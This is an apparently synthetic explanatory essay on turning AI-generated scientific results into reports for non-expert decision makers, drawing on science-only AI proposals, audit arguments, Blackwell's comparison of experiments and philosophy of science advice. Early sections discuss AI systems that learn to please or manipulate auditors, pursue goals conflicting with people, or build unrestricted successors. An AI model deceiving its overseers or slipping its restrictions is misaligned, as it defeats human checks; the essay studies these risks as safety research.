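# Making machine-generated scientific results usable by non-expert decision makers

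## Science-only AI and the step from a result to a decision

AI systems produce scientific results such as protein structures, designs for new materials and mathematical proofs. The people with authority to act on these results often lack the training to check them by the methods of the field. Such people are called non-expert decision makers here. Examples include a health minister deciding whether to fund a vaccine, a judge ruling on a chemical spill and a farmer choosing seed for the spring.

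Ministers and judges have long relied on experts to bridge the gap between a scientific result and a decision. One proposal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing harm, would deliberately widen this gap. It would build a science-only AI, a powerful system confined to science, mathematics and engineering in both training and use, and kept from learning about people. The proposal is appealing because a system with no information about people should be worse at deceiving them. But it would also lack information about the people who have to read its results.

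### The proposal to do without human models

The case for such a system rests largely on *Thoughts on Human Models* by Kumar and Garrabrant (2019). A human model is anything inside an AI system that represents how people think, judge, prefer or behave. Much safety research deliberately relies on human models. Nobody can write down human values in full, so researchers have a system learn them from what people say, choose or approve. Kumar and Garrabrant worried that what people approve of with limited time and information can differ from what they would want on reflection. Optimising hard for a proxy such as approval tends to break the link between the proxy and what it stands for, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

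A year later, Hubinger (2020) turned the idea into a training plan, which he called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect the network's internal computations, using methods called transparency tools, to make sure that the model was not reasoning about anything outside these problems. Hubinger expected that a system without detailed models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick its operators.

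He did not think the sandbox guaranteed safety. He thought that, at the limit of capability, the best solver of STEM problems would probably have instrumental goals that put it in conflict with people, and that a model restricted to physics could still build another model without that restriction. He also thought science-only AI might bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI through protein folding or nanotechnology alone, but that a system unable to reason about humans could not help with research on aligning AI with them.

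### The independent audit

In an independent audit, people judge output that has not been shaped to please them. Kumar and Garrabrant explain the value of such an audit with the example of designing a mass transit system for a new city. Suppose that engineers have built an artificial general intelligence, a system that can work across most intellectual tasks, and want it to design the transit system. They are not sure that it is safe, so they run it in isolation on data from an invented city, and then from stranger invented cities, to see whether its performance holds up. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The engineers must now decide whether to give it the real city's data and build the resulting design.

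The engineers' only evidence is that the designs look good to them, and the strength of that evidence depends on why they look good. If the system contains no model of people, the most likely explanation is that it has learned a lot about transit, since good transit designs tend to look good. If it does contain a model of people, the designs may look good partly because they suit the tastes of whoever inspects them. In that case, the engineers cannot tell a good design from one that is merely pleasing, because they can only use their own judgement, which the system has learned to satisfy.

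Bayes' rule can illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers. Suppose half of all designs are good, and a good design looks good to the engineers nine times in ten. If a bad design looks good one time in ten, a design that passes inspection is good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.90. If the system has learned what engineers approve of, so that a bad design looks good eight times in ten, the probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. This is barely above the 0.50 probability before inspection, so the engineers' approval has lost nearly all its value as evidence, even though they are just as careful as before.

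Kumar and Garrabrant explain the general point using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Human models raise the mutual information between a system's output and its auditors' judgement, which makes the audit less independent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who revises from past exam papers. A high mark is then weaker evidence that the student understands the subject than the same mark would be after ordinary study.

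Leaving out human models does not make the audit fully independent. Engineers who spot a flawed design will reject it, debug the system and run it again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws escape them. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They argue, without offering a measurement, that it is a weaker pressure than a human model inside the system. Training aimed directly at truth is subject to similar pressure, since according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it can inadvertently reward subtler deception.

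The same essay gives other reasons for caution. A bug may do more damage in a system that holds detailed information about what people want, because the very worst outcomes depend on that information. A good psychological model of a person also makes it easier to manipulate them. The audit argument bears most directly on readers, but it assumes that the people judging a result can follow the arguments for it. The engineers can follow the arguments that come with the transit designs, but a mayor given the same file could not audit it at all.

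### What the restriction costs

Kumar and Garrabrant did not regard their case as decisive, and they described the difficulties. It is not obvious how to put a system without human models to good use. Their proposal requires humans, or systems that do not model humans, to turn a useful task into a well-specified one that makes no reference to people. Written specifications are fragile because they usually leave out things that people care about. That is one reason researchers moved towards having machines infer what people mean, and it is hard to see how a machine could do so without modelling them.

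The tasks also give the system information about people. A description of a transit problem, for example, will include something about passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever wrote it. A system that knows nothing about people is therefore probably impossible, and the realistic aim is one that knows little about them.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, took the complaint about usefulness further. He argued that it takes information to single out the behaviour people want from all the ways an AI system could behave, and that each bit halves the remaining possibilities. On this view, the most useful system is the one that obtains, and correctly interprets, the most bits about what people want. Such a system would understand people very well, even if nobody set out to build a human model into it. Avoiding human models therefore limits how well a system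 can perform. Shah doubted that developers would accept that limit for long without strong global coordination or a single actor with a large lead.

He also objected that the restriction gives up one kind of human oversight, which is feedback on how a system reasons as well as on what it concludes. Feedback on reasoning reveals a lot about the people who give it, so a developer who wants to keep that information out has to judge the system by its results, and its reasoning may then develop in ways nobody intended. In a published conversation with Shah in 2021, Garrabrant accepted that this danger is real but considered it different in kind. He thought that inspectors might learn to tell a system reasoning about physics from one reasoning about people, but that it was close to hopeless to tell a system that models people for honest purposes from one that models them to manipulate them.

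The force of the objection depends on the task, as Shah acknowledged. He favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, and he cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as proof that some scientific work needs no model of humans. Predicting a protein's shape takes few bits of information about people, many fewer than telling a hospital manager what that shape means for next year's drug budget. If Shah's accounting is right, much of the drawback of a science-only AI arguably arises when its results have to be explained to the people who use them.

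### Present systems and a near relative

Science-only AI is a design choice, and the developers of today's leading language models have chosen the opposite. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes how these models learn from a fairly indiscriminate body of internet text and are then trained to please. Text by and about people is full of information on how people think, and instructing a model to discuss only chemistry would not remove what the model had learned from it. A developer who wanted a science-only AI would have to start from different data.

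Some groups do start from different data. Polymathic AI builds large models for scientific problems from astrophysics to molecular biology. Its project lead, Shirley Ho, objects in the Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026) that chatbots learn from text, web images and YouTube videos and have no grounding in physical reality. Her concern there is whether the models can do science, not whether they are safe.

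*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes another route to a similar end. The proposed design, Scientist AI, removes the incentive to please people but keeps knowledge of people. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data records most of what people write as claims that someone made, without specifying whether they are true, and no training signal depends on what happens after anyone reads an estimate. In an example from LawZero, the organisation developing the design, the Predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns only the probability 0.05.

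The system also has an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements that bear on the question, as a proof sketch bears on a conjecture. The system can return these statements along with its numerical answer. A release layer estimates how much releasing the answer would increase the probability of certain harms, and it withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a threshold.

Calculating a result, explaining it and releasing it can therefore be separate jobs. To estimate harm, the release layer in this design has to predict what people will do with an answer, and it can do so only because the Predictor has learned about people. A science-only AI could not run that check itself. Bengio and colleagues have the Explainer propose statements that improve the prediction, but a farmer may not be able to follow the resulting chain of reasons.

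### Legibility and the audience model

Suppose that a solver, the system that produces the result, simulates a river and returns the water level at 2,000 points along the bank in each of 10,000 possible spring seasons. The file holds 20 million numbers. A mayor has until Friday to decide whether to close the riverside school. Before she can use the file, someone or something must select the numbers that concern the school, summarize them, show how uncertain they are and explain what they are based on. Whatever she receives in place of the full result is a report, whether it is a single number, a graph or a page of prose.

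Legibility is how well a given reader can understand a result, judge how much to trust it and see what it means for a decision. It depends on both the result and the reader, so the river file may be quite legible to a hydrologist but useless to the mayor.

Scientific understanding is a more demanding standard. *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) argues that understanding requires somebody to grasp the mechanisms and be able to say what would have happened under different conditions, so a printout of results is not enough. AlphaFold does not meet that standard, because it predicts how a protein folds without revealing why. The paper is about fundamental science, where understanding is the aim. The mayor can manage while knowing much less hydrology, if she knows how far to rely on the forecast and what it implies for the school.

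Anyone who writes a report for a non-expert decision maker makes assumptions about the reader's stakes, knowledge, likely misreadings and likely reactions. Together, these assumptions form an audience model.

Stakes are what the reader stands to gain or lose. A slight chance of frost matters to a fruit grower at blossom time but not to a commuter. Stakes also matter within science. Thais and colleagues note that the choice between reducing false positives and false negatives depends on values, resources and interests. The mayor faces the same choice when deciding whether to risk closing the school unnecessarily or leaving it open in a flood.

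How a result should be reported depends partly on what the reader already understands. For example, a mechanic gives another mechanic the thickness of a brake pad in millimetres, but tells the car's owner that the brakes will not last the winter.

A correct statement can still lead a reader to a wrong conclusion, and a reporter needs a model of likely misreadings to foresee this. Shoppers misread an accurate label when they take the "best before" date on a packet of rice as the day the rice becomes dangerous. Readers' likely reactions are a separate matter, because they can follow from a correct understanding. When a radio station correctly reports that petrol may run short, drivers who understand the report fill their tanks, and the shortage comes sooner.

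### Who has to model the reader

The river file gives some support to the claim that someone must model the reader, in this case the mayor, since nothing in its 20 million numbers identifies the few that matter to a school. But it gives no support to the claim that the solver must do the modeling. A clinical thermometer contains no information about parents, yet they use one successfully because other people modeled the audience: a manufacturer chose the scale, and a doctor told them at what reading to call.

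A translator is the person or separate system that turns the solver's result into a report for a given reader. With a translator, the solver can in principle work without a model of humans, and its raw output keeps the evidential value that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to protect. It is less clear whether the translator may itself be an AI system that models humans. Kumar and Garrabrant allow only humans and systems that do not model humans to prepare tasks. If the same rule applied to reporting results, the translator would have to be a person, or a program with no more information about the mayor than the solver has.

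If a developer relaxes the rule, the translator can fit its reports to what readers like, and the audit problem returns, this time for the report. This is still an improvement, because a hydrologist can check the report against the solver's file, which the translator did not produce. The mayor cannot do this herself and has to rely on someone who can.

The separation also has to hold while the system is in use. If developers adjust the solver whenever readers find its results confusing or unwelcome, those adjustments bring readers' preferences into the solver, much as repeated debugging brought in the engineers' blind spots in the transit example. Follow-up questions have a similar but smaller effect. If a translator asks the solver to rerun the river simulation with a flood wall around the school, it passes on a little of what the mayor cares about.

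## Whether a short report can serve every reader equally

Other people besides the mayor want information from the river file. A farmer has to decide whether to move his cattle, an insurer has to set a premium, and the next town downstream has a school of its own. If one short report were the best for all of them, a translator could write it from the science alone, without knowing what anyone had at stake. In the early 1950s, statisticians worked out the condition under which one report is better than another for everybody, but it is strict and most short reports don't meet it.

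### Shortening without loss

Some results can be shortened a great deal without losing any information about the question they answer. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin ten times to estimate how often it lands heads in the long run. She can report the whole sequence or only the number of heads. Seven heads can occur in 120 different orders, all equally likely whatever the coin's bias, so a reader who knows the count would learn nothing more about the bias from the order. Statisticians call the count a sufficient statistic. In general, a summary T(X) of data X is sufficient for an unknown quantity θ if, once T(X) is known, the probabilities of the remaining details of X do not depend on θ.

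A summary is sufficient only for a particular question and under particular assumptions. A count of heads, for example, leaves out the order of the coin tosses, which matters if the reader suspects that the tosser's wrist tired towards the end. If a mayor asks how likely the school is to flood, and accepts the 10,000 simulated seasons as equally credible, the fraction of seasons in which water reaches the school door can replace all 20 million numbers. But a farmer cannot use that fraction to work out how likely his own field is to flood.

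### Blackwell's ordering

*Comparison of Experiments* (1951), by the statistician David Blackwell, gives a general way to compare experiments. It defines an experiment as anything that yields a signal whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. A report on a machine's result fits this definition if the result is treated as the state.

Blackwell studied two ways in which an experiment α can be better than an experiment β. He took one from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman: α is more informative than β if, in every decision problem, a person with α can achieve any expected losses that she could have achieved with β. This covers every possible reader, whatever she has at stake. The other concerns the signals alone. α is sufficient for β if someone who holds α's signal could manufacture β's signal from it, by a procedure that does not depend on the true state. In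 symbols,

P(t | θ) = Σₛ Q(t | s) P(s | θ),

where s is a signal from α, t is a signal from β, and the conversion probabilities Q(t | s) are the same for every state θ. β is then a garbling of α. The conversion may merge several signals into one, which discards information, or it may add noise, as a clerk does who copies down one flood level in ten wrongly. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* adds the obvious warning that a garbling cannot restore what it discards.

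Sufficiency makes α more informative because a person who holds α can garble it herself and then do whatever she would have done with β, so she cannot be worse off. The converse is harder to prove and matters more to report writers. If β is not a garbling of α, somebody would do better with β in some decision. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for worlds with two possible states and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein settled it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without this restriction.

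One report is at least as good as another for every decision maker only if someone could produce the second from the first by discarding information or adding noise. Usually, neither of two summaries of the same file can be produced from the other in this way, because each contains information that the other omits.

### Two towns on one river

Suppose the river will run low, medium or high this spring, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the machine can predict which with certainty. Two towns can each put up flood barriers at a cost of 3. A town that needs barriers but lacks them loses 10. Town A, close to the water, needs barriers if the river runs medium or high. Town B, further up the bank, needs them only if it runs high.

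Town A has a 0.5 chance of needing barriers. Doing nothing would cost it 5.0 on average, so without a report it builds them for 3.0. Town B has a 0.2 chance of needing them. Doing nothing would cost it 2.0 on average, less than the barriers would, so without a report it doesn't build.

Now suppose the machine sends both towns the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the question is "medium or above?", town A learns exactly what it needs. It builds in half of all springs, and its expected loss falls to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Town B is safe if the answer is "no", but a "yes" leaves a 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 chance that the river will run high. Doing nothing would then cost town B 4 on average, so it builds too. Its expected loss is also 1.5, but in three out of five of the springs when it builds, the river doesn't run high and the money is wasted.

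If the question is "high?", town B builds one spring in five, and its expected loss is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Town A builds after a "yes". After a "no", it still faces a 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 chance of a medium flood, and its expected loss from doing nothing would be 3.75, so it builds then too. Its expected loss is therefore 3.0, the same as with no report.

| Report sent to both towns | Expected loss, town A | Expected loss, town B |
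|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| "Medium or above?" | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "High?" | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Exact level | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Neither question is best for both towns, and Blackwell's condition explains why. A clerk can't turn answers to "medium or above?" into answers to "high?", because "yes" covers both medium and high springs. He can't go the other way either, because "no" to "high?" covers both low and medium springs. The only other way to sort three levels into two groups is to ask "medium?". This is worse still, with expected losses of 2.9 and 2.0, because its "no" groups the safest springs with the most dangerous.

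The two towns' interests conflict because one short report has to serve both. Sending the exact level would remove the conflict, since each town would get its best value. Sending each town its own one-bit report, "medium or above?" for A and "high?" for B, would also remove it.

A reporter who must choose a single question needs to know the levels at which each town floods and the costs of 3 and 10. With those costs, a town should build whenever its chance of needing barriers exceeds 3/10. The reporter needs only the stakes from the audience model, not the psychology. How the councillors think, what frightens them and whether they trust machines do not affect the choice, because the calculation assumes that both towns know what "medium" means, update their probabilities correctly and act on the result. Real towns may do none of this, so the example gives the least that a reporter must know,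 and even that includes information the science does not contain.

Even a reporter who knows the stakes must still decide how much weight to give each town, which hydrology cannot determine. If the reporter adds the two losses, "medium or above?" is the better question, with a total loss of 3.0 against 3.6 for "high?". If town B counts for more than five-thirds as much as town A, perhaps because more people live there, "high?" is better.

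Blackwell's ordering is so demanding because it must hold for every possible reader. A reporter who can rule some readers out can rank more reports. If every town on the river stood as low as town A, a report answering "medium or above?" would be more useful to all of them than one answering "high?", although neither is a garbling of the other.

### Reporting to an audience and deciding for it

The towns were free to interpret the machine's answer as they liked. The economists Andrews and Shapiro (2021) point out in *A Model of Scientific Communication* that statistical theory often assumes no such freedom. In the classical theory, which they call the decision model, an analyst announces an estimate that is scored by its distance from the truth, as if everyone had to act on that number. In their communication model, the analyst sends a report to people who differ in their beliefs or aims.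 Each of them uses it to decide what to do, and the report is scored by how well each of them then fares. In both models, the analyst is benevolent and has no wish to steer anyone.

The two models can rank the same pair of reports in opposite orders. In one example, an analyst runs a trial of deworming drugs and compares the weight gained by treated and untreated children. Several governments will use the report to decide how much to subsidise the drugs. Everyone agrees that the drugs cannot reduce weight gain, but in a small trial the treated children may still happen to gain less. The analyst must then choose whether to report the negative difference or replace it with zero.

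If the governments had to adopt the reported figure, zero would be better for all of them than a negative number, because the true effect cannot be negative and zero is closer to it. If they are free to interpret the figure, the negative estimate is better, because the further it falls below zero, the stronger the evidence that the true effect is small. A government can still treat a negative estimate as zero when it sets the subsidy.

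Invented numbers show how much a reported zero can hide. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that the drugs add nothing and that they add 0.5 kg, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.5 kg. An estimate of zero lowers the probability of a real benefit from 0.50 to 0.38, and an estimate of −1 kg lowers it to 0.08. If the analyst reports every negative estimate as zero, a government that receives a zero learns only that the estimate was zero or less, and the probability falls to 0.24 in every such case. A government willing to pay for the drugs at any probability above 0.20 will then pay even after a trial that estimated −1 kg.

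Researchers seem to behave as the communication model predicts. In a South African trial published in 1996, 15 treated children gained 0.9 kg on average and 14 children on a placebo gained 1.0 kg. A later review found four studies with negative estimates, including this one, and none of them replaced its estimate with zero. The trial's report gave both groups' averages without stating the difference. In Andrews and Shapiro's model, this is better than reporting only the difference, because the two averages together are a sufficient statistic and the difference alone is not. A reader who already knows how fast untreated children grow can use the separate averages.

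Andrews and Shapiro show an even sharper conflict with a trial in which every treatment does equally well. An analyst who has to prescribe for everyone should pick one at random, because refusing to choose leaves patients untreated. An analyst who reports to doctors should tell them about the tie, since some doctors have other grounds for preferring one drug. In this example, any way of reporting that is defensible for one analyst is inferior to some alternative for the other. Andrews and Shapiro found such a tie reported openly in UpToDate, a reference service for doctors. It advised choosing among a common class of antidepressants by factors such as the patient's preference, because none was clearly more effective.

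A translator that sends each reader a recommendation is making the decision, which is harmless only if all its readers would decide alike. Andrews and Shapiro accept that the decision model fits some cases, such as a committee choosing which treatment a government will reimburse for everybody. With a single reader whose beliefs and stakes the analyst knows, the two models give the same result, and the best report is the best decision. But they note that one reader who knows something the analyst doesn't is equivalent to a varied audience. The mayor is such a reader if she knows that the church hall, where the pupils would go, has no heating this week.

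In the appendix to their paper, Andrews and Shapiro define a quantity that shows how short a report can be without leaving any reader worse off. They sort the possible results into groups so that, within each group, every reader has at least one decision that is right for all the results. They call the smallest possible number of such groups the effective size of the data. In the flood example it is three, because town A must separate low from medium and town B must separate medium from high. A yes-or-no report can distinguish only two groups. If the readers were instead a hundred towns that all stood as low as town A, the effective size would be two, however many numbers the file held. The length a report needs therefore depends on how much its readers' decisions differ. More readers or a larger file do not by themselves require a longer report.

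One result favours short reports when the analyst cares only about the reader who does worst and the audience is convex, meaning that for any two readers there is a third whose beliefs are a blend of theirs. Under mild technical conditions, the analyst can then do no better than to send only the recommendation that best protects the worst-off reader. More detail does not help because a reader torn between two opinions cannot use the detail that would help someone who firmly held either. However, this standard ignores the losses of other readers, who may lose a good deal from the missing detail.

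### Rudner's argument

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s over much the same question, whether scientists who give advice can leave values to the people they advise. Their arguments rarely mention the reader's time, but when the reader is a non-expert decision maker, which argument works can depend on how much time that reader has. McLean, the British government's chief science adviser, remarks in Rice University's *Why governments need science advice* that senior officials do not have time to read everything they are sent. Suppose the reader has ten minutes, enough for 2,500 words at an ordinary pace.

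The modern debate began with Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People would want high confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, and much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

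A yes-or-no answer from a machine raises the same issue when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose the estimated chance of a flood is 0.2. A town where barriers cost 1 and would prevent a loss of 10 should build them, because its threshold is 0.1, but Town A should not, because its threshold is 0.3. Whoever chooses the probability at which the answer changes from "no" to "yes" is therefore assuming how bad a missed flood is compared with an unnecessary barrier, whether or not they state that assumption.

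A yes-or-no answer is ideal for a reader in a hurry, but it follows from Rudner's argument that she is acting on someone else's estimate of how serious her mistakes would be.

### Jeffrey and Steele on reporting probabilities

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave each user to combine that probability with their own stakes. He argued that the same hypothesis bears on many decisions and a mistake has different consequences in each, so the scientist has no single set of consequences to take into account. For example, neither of the two towns could complain if the machine reported the probability of each flood level.

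Jeffrey's reply works for a reader with ten minutes if the question is settled and narrow. The mayor can understand "a 31 per cent chance that water reaches the school" in a few seconds and weigh it against the cost of a closure.

But someone has to choose the hypothesis first. Town B needs the probability of "high" and can't use the probability of "medium or above" instead. A separate probability for every place on the river isn't enough either. An ambulance driver who can use either of two bridges needs to know how likely they are to flood together. If each bridge has a 0.2 chance of flooding, the chance that both flood could be anything from 0 to 0.2. To answer all such questions, the machine would have to report the probability of every combination of events along the bank. Following Jeffrey's advice would then mean publishing everything, and ten minutes would no longer be enough. To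 report only the important probabilities, the adviser needs some idea of what matters to the reader.

Rudner had foreseen the proposal to report probabilities, and he answered that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, strengthened both his main argument and this reply. She held that science advisers must make value judgements for deep-seated pragmatic reasons. An adviser has to convert her beliefs to the standard scale used in the policy process, which has only a few coarse steps. When a belief does not fit one step, she must choose which way to err, and the errors have different consequences.

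A scale of this kind is a garbling, so the losses it causes can be calculated. Suppose an adviser calls anything below one chance in three "unlikely", and that half of the events she describes this way have a probability of 0.02 and half have a probability of 0.30. A riverside hospital loses 1 if it moves its patients and 10 if it floods with them inside, so it should move them whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 0.1. If it is told only that a flood is "unlikely", it faces an average chance of 0.16, so it moves its patients every time and loses 1. With the actual numbers, it would stay put at 0.02, with an expected loss of 0.2, and move at 0.30, with a loss of 1, for an average of 0.6. The hospital therefore loses an extra 0.4 on average when it gets the word instead of the number. A farm that would act only above 0.5 loses nothing extra, because it would not act in either case. These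 calculations assume that readers understand the word as the adviser means it. Psychologists have studied misunderstandings of such words in experiments on verbal probability scales.

Such a scale is safe for readers whose threshold falls on one of its boundaries, or who would act the same way across a whole step. Whoever sets the boundaries therefore decides which readers the scale will serve poorly, much like the reporter who chose between "medium or above?" and "high?".

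Steele wrote about human advisers, and part of her argument doesn't apply to a solver, which doesn't need a coarse scale because it can output 0.3127 as easily as "unlikely". But a busy reader still needs one. A minister who has ten minutes to read 60 probabilities has ten seconds for each, and she will either ask someone to group them into a few classes or do it herself.

### Betz and the hedged report

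*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) defends the view that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. Betz argued that in a democracy, elected institutions should set collective goals, not a handful of experts through their findings. He agreed with Rudner's followers that a scientist who has to make a plain claim under uncertainty, such as that dioxins do or do not cause cancer, must decide which risks of error to tolerate, and that the evidence does not dictate that decision. But scientists can give policy advice in hedged claims instead, by reporting ranges, working through several models side by side, or stating what follows if one tolerates a given rate of error.

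This goes further than Jeffrey, because many of Betz's hedges contain no probability. The evidence may support no more than "this outcome is consistent with what we know." Betz based his model on a guidance note from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The note distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a quantity for which scientists can give a full probability distribution, and suggests a form of statement for each. If experts cannot agree on a range for a quantity, Betz would have them state its order of magnitude instead.

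The philosopher Heather Douglas had already objected that hedging only moves the value judgement to the assessment of uncertainty. An adviser who states an uncertainty must still judge that she has assessed it accurately enough, which depends on what would follow if she were wrong. Betz answered that the objection succeeds only if every hedged claim carries a serious risk of error. He argued that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the statement that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic, which people rely on without asking for a value judgement.

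This has some force as an answer to Douglas, but a secure statement isn't necessarily useful. "A high flood is possible" is a safe statement every spring, but if the machine sent it every year, the towns' expected losses would stay at 3.0 and 2.0, the same as with no report. Betz does not recommend hedging more than the evidence requires, and he would want a machine that knows the flood level to report it. His argument settles which statements an adviser may make without relying on values, but not which of them to give a reader who can take in only a few.

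Betz imagines a frank scientist who tells policy makers that she cannot predict the effects of their options, that option A might have certain consequences, and that she can rule out certain others for option B. The speech is about 240 words long and would take less than two minutes, but only because Betz writes the consequences as symbols, with dots where the list continues. In a real case, the scientist would have to replace the symbols with consequences such as closed roads, lost harvests and higher premiums, and decide how many to name and in what order.

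Sensitivity analysis, which Betz also recommends, has the same weakness. Suppose a study of dioxins allows three readings of ambiguous data, two models of how the dose causes harm and three levels of statistical significance. That gives 18 estimates for one question, or 72 with four policy options, and the minister has a little over eight seconds for each. The adviser can report only the lowest and highest estimates for each option, but then a minister whose own toxicologists have good grounds for preferring one of the models can't find that model's estimates.

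Stephen John argued in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, that the IPCC does not escape the need to "translate" claims. Translating the IPCC's own language seems to take a lot of work. Dethier (2023) explains that the IPCC uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence and often combines them. For example, it has expressed high confidence that a doubling of carbon dioxide is "likely" to warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C in the long run. A reader has to understand that "likely" describes the range and "high confidence" describes the claim that the range is likely. A reader can manage this once, but a ten-minute briefing may contain 20 such sentences.

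Betz acknowledges a related worry, that policy makers may ignore advice because it is too nuanced. He complains that the philosophers who raised it provide no detailed evidence, but he agrees that it needs investigation. If policy makers do ignore nuanced advice, one would expect to see this among those in a hurry.

Hedging can still help a translator. *Values Bias and Replicability*, a later defence of the value-free ideal, adopts it as one of two strategies, on the grounds that scientists with different values make different methodological choices and so reach inconsistent results. Translators with different values could likewise write different reports from the same file, and a reader who saw only one report would not notice the difference. If a hedged statement spells out its assumptions, an expert on the reader's staff can at least see where the reports differ.

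John has also proposed that advisers present many of the relevant perspectives, each with its own values attached. *On Elephants and Octopuses* argues instead for integrating the perspectives before they reach policy makers. If the minister has ten minutes, five perspectives get two minutes each, and she has to weigh them herself. An integrated report lets her spend all ten minutes on one account, but the advisers have then done part of the weighing for her.

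### Publishing everything

A developer could avoid choosing by releasing the whole file. Blackwell's ordering seems to favour this, since every summary is a garbling of the file and so cannot be better than the file for any reader. The same holds in Andrews and Shapiro's model, and if readers' beliefs differ in enough ways, any shortening makes some reader worse off.

These theorems assume that readers extract everything a report contains, without time or effort. At one number a second, the mayor would see 600 of the river file's 20 million numbers in ten minutes, and reading them all would take 231 days without a break. Although she receives the complete file, she takes in only a garbling of it, which she makes herself, in a hurry and without knowing which parts matter.

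Suppose each of the two towns receives a file that contains the exact flood level and has a probability q of finding it in time, whatever the level is. A town that fails to find it effectively has no report. Town A's expected loss is then 1.5q + 3.0(1 − q), and town B's is 0.6q + 2.0(1 − q). Unless the search is certain to succeed, town A is better off with the one-bit answer to "medium or above?", which gives it an expected loss of 1.5 without a search. That question suits town B poorly, but even town B is better off with the one-bit answer than the full file if its chance of finding the level is less than about 36 per cent.

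Bulk release, which some developers of scientific AI already practise, helps readers who have time, software or access to a hydrologist. Publishing a short report with the file leaves those readers as well off as before and gives the others something they can use. But someone still has to write the short report and decide which readers it should serve.

A reader can take over part of the choice if she can put a question to a published file instead of reading it. Town B's council could ask "high?" and town A's could ask "medium or above?", and each would get the one-word answer most useful to it. Neither the solver nor a translator would need to know the towns' stakes in advance, because each town's question would reflect them. This works as long as the reader knows what to ask. For example, a mayor who doesn't know that the road to the school floods before the school does will ask about the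 school rather than the road.

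## Choosing which results to release

Readers can only ask questions about published files, so the developer must first choose which results to release. Checking that the results are correct isn't enough. The river file covers 2,000 points along the bank, and a program could write a true sentence for each of the 1,999,000 pairs of points, comparing how often the two flood. Nearly all of these sentences would be useless to the mayor. Mathematics has even more correct but useless results, because anyone can keep adding 1 to both sides of a true equation to get new ones.

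A machine that produces many results needs a filter for interest as well as one for correctness. Unlike correctness, interest depends on who is reading.

### How discovery programs measure interest

Researchers who wrote programs to invent mathematics faced this problem long before language models. *On the notion of interestingness in automated mathematical discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) surveys five such programs and compares the measures their designers used to pick out promising concepts and conjectures. The measures covered plausibility, novelty, surprise, complexity, applicability and usefulness for a task set by the user.

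A program can check whether a conjecture is plausible without a model of the reader. It tests the conjecture on stored examples and drops it if one of them is an exception. Applicability, the share of stored examples that a concept covers, is also a property of the mathematics, not the reader.

Novelty, surprise and complexity all involve assumptions about what the reader knows. Graffiti, a program by the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz, proposes inequalities between properties of graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It keeps a new inequality only if, for at least one stored graph, the inequality gives a tighter bound than all those already kept. In effect, Fajtlowicz assumed that the reader had seen all the earlier conjectures and wanted something they did not provide. Colton's program, HR, scores a conjecture as more surprising if the concepts it connects were built in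 largely different ways, and a concept as more complex if it took more steps to build. The number of steps is a rough guide to how hard a person will find the concept.

These assumptions can be wrong. HR came up with the idea of whole numbers that are divisible by the number of their divisors, such as 9, which has three divisors (1, 3 and 9). The idea was new to the program, but two mathematicians had published it in 1990 under another name. People make the same mistake with much larger systems. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that already existed, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts.

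Usefulness is the only one of the six measures that accounts for what is at stake for the reader. The user supplies this information, for example by asking the program for a concept that separates one group of examples from another. None of the measures accounts for how people are likely to misread a result or react to it. A theorem that made it easy to break the encryption used by banks could score well on all six and still do great harm if published.

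A science-only AI could use all of these measures, because each is a formula applied to definitions and examples. The choice of formulas and their weights reflects the programmers' taste, but it contains very little information about people.

### A language model as the judge of interest

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) use far more information about people in *OMNI*. They were choosing what a learning program should practise next, which is difficult in a similar way to choosing what to publish. A simulated world offers endless tasks, and most of those that are neither too easy nor too hard are dull variations, such as collecting three pieces of wood instead of two. Zhang and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a formula for interest that would still measure interest once a program was optimised to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. They instead told a language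 model which tasks the program already did well and asked it which of the others were interesting. Programs trained on its choices learned more than programs given random tasks, or tasks chosen only because the program was making progress on them.

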